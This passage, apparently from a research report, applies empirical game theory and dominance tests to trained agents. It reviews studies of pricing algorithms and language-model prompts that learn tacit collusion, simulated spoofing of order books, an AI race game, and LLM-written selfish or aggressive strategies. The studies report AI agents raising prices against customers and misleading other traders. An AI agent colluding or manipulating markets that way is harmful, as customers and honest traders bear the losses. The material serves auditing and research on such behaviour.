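At infinite $\alpha$ the ranking depends only on which of two payoffs is larger. Rowland and colleagues use this to bound the number of episodes needed. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference between any two of a player's payoffs against the same opponents, and let scores lie between $-B$ and $B$. With $n$ players and $|S|$ profiles, simulating each profile

$$m_s > \frac{8 B^2}{\Delta^2} \ln \frac{2 n |S|}{\delta}$$

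times recovers the response graph exactly with probability at least $1 - \delta$. This is Hoeffding's bound with an allowed error of $\Delta/2$ in every payoff. If single scores in the rock-paper-scissors example lie between −1.1 and 1.1, 95% confidence takes 6,926 episodes per profile. More simulation makes the analyst surer of the copy's 11.6%, but it doesn't lower that figure.

The bound for finite $\alpha$ is much larger, because a small error in one takeover probability can in principle shift mass throughout the system. For the same game with 50 individuals per population and $\alpha = 0.1$, Rowland and colleagues' formula requires more than $10^{59}$ episodes per profile to get every mass within 0.05. In their experiments on football and poker, about a thousand episodes per profile gave reasonably accurate rankings. Nobody can run enough episodes to get the formula's guarantee, so an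 analyst using finite $\alpha$ has to rely on experiments like these.

In practice nobody knows $\Delta$ in advance. Rowland and colleagues' algorithm ResponseGraphUCB avoids the need for it:

1. List every pair of profiles that differ in one player's strategy.
2. Simulate profiles from unresolved pairs, keeping a confidence interval for each payoff.
3. Remove a pair once the two intervals for the deviating player no longer overlap.
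4. Stop when the list is empty, and rank the strategies from the resulting graph.

With suitable confidence intervals, the whole graph is correct with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The algorithm assumes no exact ties. It would never stop on the original road, because Left and Right both earn exactly 1 against Force.

Near-ties are also hard to resolve. The football table required 900 comparisons, and the stricter versions of the algorithm used up their budget of 100,000 episodes before finishing. Some versions kept simulating one pair until they had resolved it. When Rowland and colleagues required very high confidence, these versions used most of the budget on a few profiles and got more arrows wrong than when the required confidence was lower. An auditor with a limited budget should first simulate the comparisons that could move the dangerous strategy into or out of a sink component.

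Rowland and colleagues also show how to turn intervals on payoffs into an interval on a profile's mass. The mass is one divided by the average time the populations take to return to the profile, so the calculation finds the shortest and longest average return times possible given the arrows the data leave undetermined. If the upper limit on the mass is zero for every profile containing the dangerous strategy, no payoff table consistent with the intervals gives that strategy any mass at infinite $\alpha$. The strategy could still be undominated, as the variant with Force at 3 shows.

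Later work has concentrated on reducing the amount of simulation α-Rank needs. Pieroth and Bichler (2022), in *α-Rank-Collections*, cite two 2021 papers that lower the number of samples and a 2020 paper that estimates the ranking without filling in the whole table. Their own paper deals with uncertainty about what the players want, which more simulation can't remove. They assign probabilities to several possible payoff functions, run α-Rank on the game that each combination produces, and average the results.

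One of their examples is Hawk–Dove, where two players compete for a prize. Hawk fights for it and Dove gives way. For a player who values the prize at 4 and losing a fight at −2, Hawk strictly dominates Dove. For one who values them at 2 and −4, Hawk is better only against Dove. Suppose each player is independently equally likely to be either type. If both are the first type, they always fight. If only one is, that player uses Hawk and the other gives way. If neither is, the mass divides equally between the two profiles in which exactly one player uses Hawk. Averaged over these cases, the profile in which both fight has a mass of one quarter, all from the case where Hawk is dominant for both. An auditor unsure of an agent's objective could likewise report the dominance verdict for each possible objective, along with that objective's probability.

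## Are collusion and market manipulation dominated strategies for trained agents?

Pricing software is a harder case than the narrow road because the same behaviour produces both the harm and the profit. When two sellers keep their prices high, both earn more at their customers' expense, but the sellers' payoff table doesn't include the customers' losses.

Most of the studies below use a market like this one. Two firms sell similar products that cost them 1 per unit. If they charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, firm 1 sells

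$$d_1 = \frac{e^{8-4p_1}}{e^{8-4p_1} + e^{8-4p_2} + 1}$$

and earns $(p_1 - 1)\,d_1$. The competitive price, at which neither firm gains by changing its own price alone, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.93. Working out the profits at these two prices gives:

| Own price | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
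| 1.93 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

In a single round, the collusive price is strictly dominated. But pricing software plays thousands of rounds, and as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, keeping the high price can be more profitable than cutting it if competitors punish price cuts.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple learning programs discover such rules. The programs used Q-learning, which means they kept a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation, usually charged the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes tried a random one. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished price cuts for a time, then gradually returned to high prices.

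Those programs had identical settings and trained together for about a million rounds. A firm that chooses its software independently can't count on its competitors using a program that has the same settings and trained alongside its own. Several later studies therefore treat the choice of pricing algorithm as a game, where each firm picks an algorithm and its payoff is the profit the algorithm earns.

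### A payoff table for pricing algorithms

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, built an empirical game of this kind. They first trained 500 pairs of Q-learners, which gave them 1,000 policies. For each policy they calculated what it earned with its training partner and what it earned against an opponent playing the best response to it. They then picked out three types:

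- Less colluding policies were in the bottom third with their partners and the middle third against a best response.
- Naive colluders were in the top third with their partners but the bottom third against a best response.
- Robust colluders were in the top third on both.

In the game itself, each policy plays an opponent it did not train with and keeps learning. Its learning rate, which sets how far one round's result moves its estimates, is 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005. Combining three types of policy with three learning rates gives nine strategies. The tenth is a learner that starts from random estimates and has a learning rate of 0.5.

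Luo and colleagues drew one policy for each strategy and played every pairing 100 times from random starting prices. They repeated this 40 times with new draws, so each payoff is an average over 4,000 runs. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. They redrew any pair of policies that had trained together, because such pairs could reach more than 80% of full collusion with little or no adaptation.

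They measured collusion by how far average profit $\bar r$ rises from the competitive level $\bar r^N$ towards the monopoly level $\bar r^M$:

$$\text{collusion index} = \frac{\bar r - \bar r^N}{\bar r^M - \bar r^N}.$$

When both firms had costs of 1, one pure equilibrium was for both to use naive colluders with a learning rate of 0.5, and these pairs reached an index of about 70%. A mixed equilibrium reached about 50%. In the paper's results table, firms in this mixed equilibrium use naive colluders at 0.5 about half the time and robust colluders at one of the three learning rates otherwise, but the paper's text lists only three of these four strategies.

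The 70% and 50% figures come from a plot of running averages over 100 rounds. The payoffs that determine the equilibria cover all 10,000 rounds, including early rounds when the policies are still adjusting to each other, and they imply less collusion. The last column below is approximate because it is calculated from the published payoffs, which have only two decimals.

| Game | Strategies used in equilibrium | Collusion index over the whole run |
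|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, both costs 1 (pure) | Naive colluders, rate 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Q-learning, both costs 1 (mixed) | Naive colluders at 0.5, robust colluders at all rates | Just over 1/3 |
| The same, but 3,000 rounds | Mostly robust colluders at 0.005 | 1/5 |
| Q-learning, both costs 0.8 (pure) | Less colluding policies at 0.005 | 3/10 |
| Q-learning, both costs 0.8 (mixed) | Mostly robust colluders at 0.005 | 1/5 |
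| Q-learning, costs 1 and 0.8 | High-cost firm: mostly robust colluders; low-cost firm: mostly less colluding policies | 1/4 |
| UCB, both costs 1 | Naive and robust colluders at 0.5 | 2/3 |
| GPT5-mini, both costs 1 | Two prompts with cooperative histories | 3/4 |

Lower costs reduced collusion, which Luo and colleagues attribute to a stronger temptation to undercut. A shorter horizon left less time to recover from being exploited, and robust colluders became more common.

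Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists when costs are unequal, because the low-cost firm does better by competing. Calvano and colleagues found an index of 75.9% with an even larger cost difference, but both of their firms used the same algorithm settings. Even in Luo and colleagues' results, profits over the whole run were about a quarter of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Most of the gain went to the low-cost firm, which earned 0.36, compared with 0.31 under competition. Its rival earned 0.19, compared with 0.17.

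### Other algorithms and language models

The second algorithm in the study, UCB (upper confidence bound), favours prices that have been profitable and adds a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. Among UCB strategies, naive and robust colluders with a learning rate of 0.5 appeared in both pure and mixed equilibria, and firms colluded more than they did with Q-learning.

Luo and colleagues then added the Q-learner with random starting estimates to the UCB table. In the Q-learning game, most trained strategies had exploited it easily, and they call it "strategically dominated" there. In the expanded UCB table, however, it was part of a pure equilibrium and had a probability of 0.48 in the mixed one. A firm that had discarded it after the first analysis would have given up one of the best replies to a UCB rival.

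For language models, the researchers used GPT5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 50-round games with four possible prices. Each strategy was a prompt that could include a hint about how to play and a history of earlier games against some opponent. The researchers selected six of 24 combinations of model, hint and history for the payoff table. All six used GPT5-mini because the even smaller GPT5-nano mostly went straight to the competitive price.

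Two prompts survived in equilibrium. The first advised the model to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it, and included a history of play against tit-for-tat. The second gave no advice but included a history of play against a robustly colluding Q-learner. The first earned 0.29 against itself and the second earned 0.30, but each earned 0.31 against the other, so the two firms use different prompts in the pure equilibria. With neither advice nor history in the prompt, the model mostly played competitively and earned 0.23 against itself.

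Agents given the other four prompts earned roughly 0.05 to 0.06 less than the equilibrium payoff. Noise is unlikely to explain the difference, even with confidence intervals as wide as they are here, at about ±0.008. Most of the prompts led to play resembling a grim trigger, which cooperates until the rival undercuts and then competes permanently. The model with the tit-for-tat history was more forgiving. Against some rivals, it kept trying high prices after long stretches of competition until cooperation resumed.

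This is good evidence that a collusive prompt can be a best response to another collusive prompt, but six prompts are a tiny sample of what a firm could write, so it is weak evidence that no other prompt would beat either of them. The researchers also supplied the cooperative histories, and without one, a firm's model would have started from competitive play in most cases.

### Auditing the collusion result

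Naive colluders form a pure equilibrium in the ten-strategy game, so they aren't strictly dominated there. The published payoffs support this reasonably well. A naive colluder with a learning rate of 0.5 earns 0.28 against a copy of itself, and to two decimals no other strategy in the table earns more against it. Allowing for rounding, no mixture of strategies can dominate it by more than about 0.01, a twelfth of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit.

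It is less certain that the naive colluder is exactly a best response to itself, because four other strategies also earn 0.28 against it: the three robust colluders and the less colluding policy with the same learning rate. The unrounded payoffs presumably differ, but a firm would lose almost nothing by choosing one of the others.

Three choices in the study's design affect how much an auditor can conclude from it.

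Luo and colleagues left out some combinations, including random starts with low learning rates and trained policies with higher ones, because preliminary experiments had found them strictly dominated. The collusive equilibrium still holds if those results were accurate and each omitted strategy is dominated by one still in the table, because a firm that could profit by switching to an omitted strategy could profit even more by switching to the one that dominates it. But the omission limits claims about which strategies are bad, since adding opponents can make a dominated strategy undominated. This is a real possibility for the random-start learner. Even in the Q-learning game, the rounded payoffs don't establish that it is strictly dominated, because the less colluding policy with a learning rate of 0.5 earns more than it does against six of the ten strategies but only ties with it against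 the other four.

Grouping policies into types also hides possible deviations. Sorting policies into thirds on each of two measures creates nine possible groups, but the game included only three. The policies in the other six could include profitable ones. Each payoff also averages over policies drawn at random from a group, whereas a real firm would test its candidates and deploy the best.

The most important omission is a policy trained to exploit colluders. By definition, naive colluders do badly against a best response. Luo and colleagues calculated that best response for frozen policies but used it only for sorting, not as a competitor. A naive colluder that keeps learning at a rate of 0.5 might adapt quickly enough to limit its losses. Training a new policy against the equilibrium strategy, as in one round of policy-space response oracles, would test this.

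The study also reports NE-regret, the loss from using a strategy while the opponent plays an equilibrium. It calculates this for only one equilibrium, the one with the most evenly spread probabilities. When both costs are 0.8, robust colluders have a regret of 0.0112 with a learning rate of 0.05 and 0.0080 with a rate of 0.5, so the faster learner looks better. In another equilibrium, which is pure, both firms use less collusive policies. Against an opponent playing that equilibrium, the robust colluder earns 0.28 at the 0.05 rate and 0.27 at 0.5, so the slower learner does better. An auditor who ranked strategies by the published regrets would miss that the order depends on the equilibrium.

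The researchers answered some of these concerns with robustness checks. To test whether collusion required firms to coordinate on a learning rate, they ran a game with naive and robust colluders at five learning rates from 0.3 to 0.7. The equilibria still had a collusion index of around 40%, but included only robust colluders. Naive colluders had regrets of 0.002 to 0.004, with confidence intervals of around ±0.0015. The change could come from the new learning rates or from a new sample of policies, and the published figures don't show which.

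A second check varied how optimistic the learners were at the start. Optimistic learners begin with estimates close to the profits from full collusion, and pessimistic ones begin closer to competitive profits. When firms could choose either, the equilibria consisted of robust colluders with the more pessimistic start, again with no naive colluders. The payoffs imply an index of about a quarter over the whole run.

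The equilibrium with 70% collusion was absent from both enlarged tables, although profits stayed above the competitive level. Within the set of algorithms tested, some collusion looks compatible with self-interest, but the evidence is much weaker for *naive* collusion.

### Would a rational firm choose a colluding algorithm?

Other researchers doubt that firms would adopt such algorithms. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) questioned the claim that Q-learning colludes autonomously. The journal version argues that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm, and that the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperforms it. Earlier experiments had made both firms start the same algorithm at the same moment, with the same settings and list of prices. The paper argues that this degree of synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel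 agreement.

In this report's terms, the argument is that committing to Q-learning isn't a best response. It doesn't follow that Q-learning is dominated, because it may still be the best reply to some rivals, such as another patient Q-learner.

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, analyzed the game between the designers of Q-learning programs. Each designer chooses a learning rate, an exploration rate (how often the program charges a random price) and a discount factor (how much future profit counts). With ten values for each, a designer has 1,000 strategies and the table has a million profiles. The researchers simulated each profile 40 times for 40,000 rounds. Competition is harsher in their market than in the one above, because the seller with the lower price gets every customer.

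Carissimo and colleagues found a single pure-strategy equilibrium, which is symmetric. Both programs have a learning rate of 0.12, explore 27.8% of the time and give future profit little weight, with a discount factor of 0.22. Prices fluctuate and average only slightly above the competitive level. The profiles with the highest joint profits pair very different programs, such as a fast learner that explores often and a slow, cautious one, with the slow one earning more. The researchers conclude that highly collusive pricing requires designers to coordinate their settings. They call this orchestration and consider it a form of explicit collusion.

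They also conclude that decaying exploration, which earlier studies used, isn't a best response. A program with decaying exploration charges mostly random prices at first and gradually stops. But every exploration rate in their grid is fixed, so the table contains no decaying program. The grid does show that fixed rates at the extremes, such as never exploring, are not mutual best responses. However, a schedule that moves from one extreme to the other can gather information early and use it later. It is an obvious deviation to test against a rival that charges random prices more than a quarter of the time.

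The result also depends on which profits are counted. The main analysis averages profit over all 40,000 rounds, so exploration lowers the average. In an appendix, Carissimo and colleagues instead evaluate only the final policies. The equilibrium then shifts to an exploration rate of 0.44 and a discount factor of 0.99, which means designers choose programs that explore heavily during training and weight future profit almost as much as present profit. Giving future profit that much weight makes punishing a price cut worthwhile.

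This helps explain why the two studies reach different conclusions. Luo and colleagues let firms train their policies at no cost and count profits only once the policies face an unfamiliar opponent. Carissimo and colleagues count profits from the first random price. A firm that can train its software in a simulator before deployment is closer to the first case, and one that has to learn from real customers is closer to the second.

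The difference also affects regulation. Carissimo and colleagues suggest that regulators require firms to show that they tuned their algorithms only for their own profit, and they propose a statistical test in which steady high prices count as evidence of coordination between designers. If Luo and colleagues are right, two firms could each tune this way and still end up charging well above the competitive level. The test would then wrongly indicate coordination, although customers would be overpaying whether or not the firms had coordinated.

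### Taking the algorithm as given

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studies what happens once both firms have committed to learning programs. He presents this as one part of the larger game and sets aside the choice of algorithm. According to Frick, den Boer and colleagues themselves showed that committing to a learning algorithm can be an equilibrium choice if the firm is patient or the algorithm learns fast enough, so faster learning would weaken their objection.

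His programs use soft actor-critic, a method that trains one neural network to set prices and another to estimate their long-run value. Q-learning updates one entry of its table at a time, while a neural network also adjusts its estimates for similar prices. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level within about 50,000 rounds, compared with about a million for Q-learning. If each round lasts an hour, 50,000 rounds take nearly six years. On average, profits rose about 30% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and individual runs ranged from 10% to 60%.

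A program may charge high prices because it hasn't learned that undercutting is profitable, so high prices alone don't establish that it is playing a best response. Frick therefore stopped the learning and forced one program to undercut its rival for a single round, at the price that would earn the most in that round. He then let both programs respond as they had learned to. In 36% of these tests, the rival's punishment made the price cut unprofitable. In the rest, the gain was usually tiny. The median gain over all the tests was 0.003% of profit across 100 rounds.

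The tests give only a lower bound on regret, because Frick did not train a new policy to exploit the programs over many rounds, and such a policy could produce larger gains. Of the deviations that were unprofitable when a program made them once, 83% were still unprofitable when it repeated them for five rounds. Frick also tried other one-round price changes, and on average they did no better than the main one. The share of unprofitable deviations does not by itself measure collusion, since it was higher, at 41%, after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive.

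More direct evidence on the choice of algorithm comes from a 2023 study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors, which Frick cites. Margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when a station adopted one alone. If those figures describe the game that firms face, a firm loses little by adopting an algorithm when its rivals don't and may gain a lot when they do, so adoption is unlikely to be a dominated strategy. However, the study measures margins at stations whose owners chose to adopt, not what each station would have earned with every alternative rule.

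### Traders that a spoofer can mislead

Market manipulation differs from collusion because the manipulator profits by misleading other traders, who would be better off if they could avoid being misled. In spoofing, a trader places large orders that it intends to cancel, so that others see demand that doesn't exist. The other traders' choices matter as much as the spoofer's. If learning from visible orders became a losing strategy, self-interested traders would stop doing it, and spoofers would have no one to mislead.

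In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) tested this in a simulated market for one security. The order book is the public list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. Traders could choose among eleven strategies. Seven, called zero intelligence, set prices from the trader's own information about the security's value and at most check the best current offer. The other four, called heuristic belief learning, use recent orders and trades to estimate how likely an offer at each price is to succeed.

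The spoofer keeps an order for 200 units just below the highest offer to buy, and moves it whenever that offer changes. Other traders deal in single units and the simulated spoofer reacts instantly, so its order never trades. The researchers varied how much the security's value fluctuated and how accurately traders could observe it, with three levels of each. They ran all nine combinations with 28 and with 65 traders, with and without a spoofer, making 36 settings.

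Without a spoofer, learning from the order book was part of an equilibrium in all but two settings. Both exceptions had 28 traders, large fluctuations in value and fairly accurate private information, so past orders predicted future prices poorly and traders had less need of them. Learning was most common where there were many traders, small fluctuations and inaccurate private information. It generally increased the total gains from trade and kept prices closer to the security's value.

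Wang and colleagues then introduced the spoofer while holding the traders' strategies fixed. In the markets with 28 traders, the learners' combined gains fell by 184 on average, while the other traders gained 19. With 65 traders, the learners lost 238 and the others gained 40. The learners' losses are about 1% and 0.5% of the maximum possible gains from trade in each market.

When traders could change strategies in response to spoofing, fewer of them learned from the order book, but some still did in equilibrium because the information in genuine orders was worth more to them than what they lost to spoofing. A strategy that is vulnerable to deception is therefore not necessarily dominated, and self-interest alone won't remove the traders the spoofer depends on.

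This conclusion relies on an approximation. To make the 28-trader market manageable, the researchers used deviation-preserving reduction to treat it as a four-player game, in which the 27 traders facing any one trader always divide into three groups of nine. The approximation should work well if payoffs change smoothly with the number of learners.

### Does manipulation pay the manipulator?

In most of these games the spoofer follows a fixed policy, so the equilibria show how others respond to spoofing without testing whether a trader would choose it. The basic spoofer never trades and earns nothing. To profit, it has to buy first, push the price up with false orders and then sell. A payoff table should therefore treat this whole sequence as one strategy and compare it with buying and selling at the same times without spoofing.

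In the simulator, this comparison favours spoofing almost by assumption, because the false orders never trade and so cost nothing. If every other trader ignores the order book beyond the best offers, the false orders have no effect and the two plans earn the same. If some traders learn from the order book and raise their prices, the plan with spoofing earns more. Spoofing would then weakly dominate honest trading. A fine, or a realistic chance that someone accepts the false order before the spoofer can cancel it, would make spoofing the less profitable plan in markets where few traders learn from the order book.

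The profit from spoofing also depends on a market's liquidity, meaning how easily traders can buy and sell without moving the price. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated markets with different levels of liquidity and found that spoofing was substantially less profitable, and harmed others less, where liquidity was high. The most profitable way to spoof also changed with liquidity, so a payoff table with only one spoofing strategy could underestimate the incentive to spoof in some markets.

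Market rules can change that incentive. Wang and colleagues propose hiding the best few price levels on each side of the order book, which makes it harder to place a false order close to the best offer without risking a trade. They also designed spoofers that submit small orders to discover the hidden prices, and found that the cost and risk of this probing exceeded the gains. Honest traders lose information too, so the rule improves the market only under some conditions.

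A trained agent can learn to manipulate a market without being programmed to. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, model a trading algorithm that learns to place orders on both sides of the book when it wants to trade on only one. Their results apply to any learning algorithm, and they find that conditions on the Nasdaq exchange favor this kind of learning. Each order is harmless alone, and the manipulation comes from placing them in a particular sequence. An auditor who checked orders individually for manipulation could therefore miss it, but entering the complete policy in a payoff table would at least measure what it earns.

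The table also has to include profits made outside the market. Many financial contracts pay according to a benchmark, a published figure calculated from recent trades. Suppose a trader holds 20 contracts that each pay 1 more for every point the benchmark rises, and can raise the benchmark one point by overpaying for shares by a total of 5. The trader gains 15 overall, but a table of share-trading profits would record only the loss of 5 and could make the manipulation look strictly dominated. Training an agent on its total profit would reward the manipulation.

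## Do deceptive and selfish strategies of language models survive in empirical games?

In the pricing study with GPT5-mini, each prompt could serve as a strategy because the researchers fixed the model, the wording and the history they supplied. Researchers studying selfishness and deception in language models have turned models into strategies in three ways, and the choice of method determines what a finding about dominance applies to.

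Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Before choosing each move, a model received the rules, the probability that the match would end and up to 20 earlier moves. The strategy being tested is the combination of model version, prompt, sampling settings and visible history, so the result doesn't cover the model after the company updates it.

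Alternatively, the model can write a program that plays for it. The program stays the same after the model is withdrawn, and anyone can read or rerun it. But a finding about that program applies only to that program, and the same model might write a different one next time.

In the third approach, the model describes a strategy in words and then turns the description into code. This takes only a couple of queries per strategy, and it separates strategic reasoning from reading a long list of moves, which language models sometimes fail to do. Studies that use this approach usually group many programs under a label such as "aggressive" and draw one at random for each match. Each row in their tables is therefore an average over programs, and a row may be dominated even if some of its programs are not.

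### A round and a whole race

Most of these experiments use games where the selfish action strictly dominates in a single round, but that doesn't determine which strategies are dominated over the whole game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played two companies developing a technology. In each round, each company chooses safe development, which moves it one step forward, or unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. Against a safe rival, a safe company earns 1 and an unsafe company earns 2.4. Against an unsafe rival, a safe company earns 0.6 and an unsafe company earns 2. Unsafe development therefore strictly dominates in a single round, earning 1.4 more whatever the rival chooses.

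From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100, or the two split it if they are tied. A winner or joint winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A company that finishes behind keeps its round earnings and never faces a setback.

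Fernández Domingos and Han compare four strategies for the whole race. Two never vary. The others copy the rival's last move, one after a safe start ("Conditionally Safe") and one after an unsafe start ("Conditionally Antisocial Safe", called the unsafe opener below). The race's rules give these expected payoffs, with the figure for a 60% maximum risk first and the figure for 90% second:

| Own strategy | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe | Against Conditionally Safe | Against the unsafe opener |
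|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 / 59 | 5.4 / 5.4 | 59 / 59 | 8.6 / 8.6 |
| Always Unsafe | 48.6 / 12.2 | 27.2 / 6.8 | 47.4 / 11.8 | 27.2 / 6.8 |
| Conditionally Safe | 59 / 59 | 16.6 / 16.6 | 59 / 59 | 26.6 / 22.4 |
| Unsafe opener | 101.8 / 97.4 | 27.2 / 6.8 | 61.6 / 46.6 | 27.2 / 6.8 |

At 60%, the unsafe opener earns more than Conditionally Safe in every column, so Conditionally Safe is strictly dominated, though only by about 0.6. At 90%, Conditionally Safe strictly dominates Always Unsafe by 9.8, even though Always Unsafe plays the dominant action in every round. The table's only pure-strategy equilibrium is for both companies to use Conditionally Safe, which agrees with what Fernández Domingos and Han report.

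At 90%, the unsafe opener isn't dominated, because it is by far the best reply to a rival who is always safe. But no equilibrium uses it, because a rival who might meet it would do better to be conditionally safe than always safe, and against a conditionally safe rival the opener earns 46.6 instead of 59.

At a maximum risk of 70%, which the experiment didn't include, the same calculation gives two pure equilibria in which both companies use the same strategy. Both companies are conditionally safe in one equilibrium and always unsafe in the other. The unsafe opener weakly dominates Always Unsafe at this risk level, so a dangerous strategy can persist once everyone uses it, even if it is weakly dominated.

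These results come from a game restricted to four strategies. At 90% risk, conditional safety is part of an equilibrium in that game but not in the full game, because a company can do better against a conditionally safe rival by developing unsafely only in round five, the first round that can end the race. The company then has a 20% chance of finishing half a step ahead and winning the whole prize. Otherwise, the rival copies the unsafe move in round six and the two tie. This strategy earns about 61.3 on average, compared with 59 for staying safe.

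Fernández Domingos and Han also ran an evolutionary model in which strategies spread by imitation. When selection was fairly strong, the model favoured Always Unsafe at 10% risk, the unsafe opener at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%. The human players followed this pattern only loosely. Among the 338 players in the main analysis, unsafe choices were common in every condition, and their frequency did not differ significantly between 60% and 90% risk. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one.

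The expected length of the game also matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The language-model studies below use the same payoffs as the eight-round version described earlier. Suppose the match ends with probability $p$ after each round, and the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Constant cooperation earns 3 per round, or $3/p$ on average. Constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or $5 + (1-p)/p$ on average, so cooperation does at least as well only if $p \le 1/2$. Payne and Alloui-Cros tested ending probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75%. At 75%, a model that always cooperates earns less on average than one that always defects, even against this opponent, who punishes defection as harshly as possible.

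In one set of tournaments, 24 agents played one another in five phases, and strategies that scored above average gained copies. Language models were almost never eliminated. The exception was a tournament in which Google's Gemini displaced all but one of its rivals. The displaced rivals included OpenAI's model, which tended to keep cooperating. This is evidence about which models this selection rule favours. However, each condition was run only once, and surviving five phases doesn't establish that a strategy is a best response to any mix of opponents.

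### Aggressive strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, published the payoffs needed for a dominance test. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, using three styles of prompt. "Default" describes the game and asks for a strategy. "Refine" then has the model criticise and rewrite its answer. "Prose" presents the dilemma as a story, such as a trade negotiation, and reveals the game only when the model must adapt its plan to it. They generated 25 strategies for each combination, which ChatGPT-4o turned into Python programs. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds. In half of the tests, noise flipped each action with a probability of 10%.

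These are the average payoffs per round for ChatGPT-4o with the Default prompt and no noise:

| Opponent's type | Aggressive earns | Cooperative earns | Neutral earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

Aggression is the best response to aggression here, so it isn't dominated. Everyone being aggressive is an equilibrium, and so is everyone being cooperative. Aggression is the better choice only if about three quarters or more of opponents are aggressive. With Claude's Default strategies, the threshold is about 95%.

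Running the linear program on all twelve of the study's tables gives these dominance margins for the aggressive type:

| Prompt | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT-4o, noise | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | −0.26 | 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.03 |
| Refine | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Prose | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Aggression is strictly dominated in ten of the twelve tables. The larger margins are fairly convincing, but the two margins of 0.03 are not. Rounding could account for 0.01 of each, and the study repeated its tournaments 20 times with the same 25 strategies per type, so the repetition doesn't reduce the effect of chance on which strategies the model wrote. Each table also covers only one model, so the tables can't show how a ChatGPT strategy would do against a Claude strategy, or what a user would gain by changing models.

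Willis and colleagues then let the types compete in a Moran process, a simple model of evolution in a small population. Twelve players all play one another, one is copied with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces a randomly chosen player. This repeats until only one type is left. Starting from eight aggressive players and two of each other type, 66 of 100 runs with ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies ended with everyone aggressive. That is almost exactly the share expected by chance, because under the payoff table aggressive, cooperative and neutral players all average 1.94 per round in the starting population.

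The process also often ended with only aggressive players, even where aggression was strictly dominated. With Claude's Refine strategies and noise, 37 of 100 runs that began with equal numbers of each type ended this way, compared with 33 expected by chance. An aggressive player in that table earns only a few percent less than the others, so it is almost as likely to be copied. The process also has no mutation, so a type that dies out by bad luck can't return.

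Noise usually made aggressive endings more common. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise disguises aggression, because a player can't tell a deliberate defection from an accident. A simpler effect may also have contributed. Under the Refine and Prose prompts, noise reduced aggression's disadvantage by more than half, which left more of the outcome to chance. A dangerous strategy can therefore survive this kind of competition even when it is in nobody's interest.

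### Imitation among hundreds of users

The follow-up, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), studied groups instead of pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for each of three games, for a total of 9,216 programs. Every game lasts 20 rounds, and players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

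- **Public goods:** each contribution is doubled and shared equally among all $n$ players. A player who keeps the contribution instead has 1 more to spend and loses $2/n$ of the return.
- **Collective risk:** everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and a player who doesn't contribute keeps 1.
- **Common pool:** players harvest a resource that regrows. Intensive harvesting doubles a player's take for the round but leaves less for later.

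In a single round of the public goods game, free-riding strictly dominates contributing by $1 - 2/n$, which is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Free-riding doesn't dominate in the collective risk game, because when exactly one more contribution is needed, contributing earns 2 and free-riding earns 1.

To see which strategies would spread, the researchers simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. After four games, each user compares results with another user chosen at random, and copies that user's model and attitude with a probability that rises with the difference in payoff. Payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1, and at the main setting the largest possible difference gives only a 73% chance of copying the better earner. Small random changes keep every combination of model and attitude available. The figures below are averages over the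 last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 65% | 89% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 82% | 57% | 91% | 23% |
| Common pool | 44% | 91% | 81% | 15% |

This dynamic clearly favours selfishness in large groups. In the public goods game, this is partly because the researchers kept the multiplier at 2, so a contributor gets back half of each contribution in a group of four but about 3% in a group of 64. Larger groups might behave differently with a larger multiplier.

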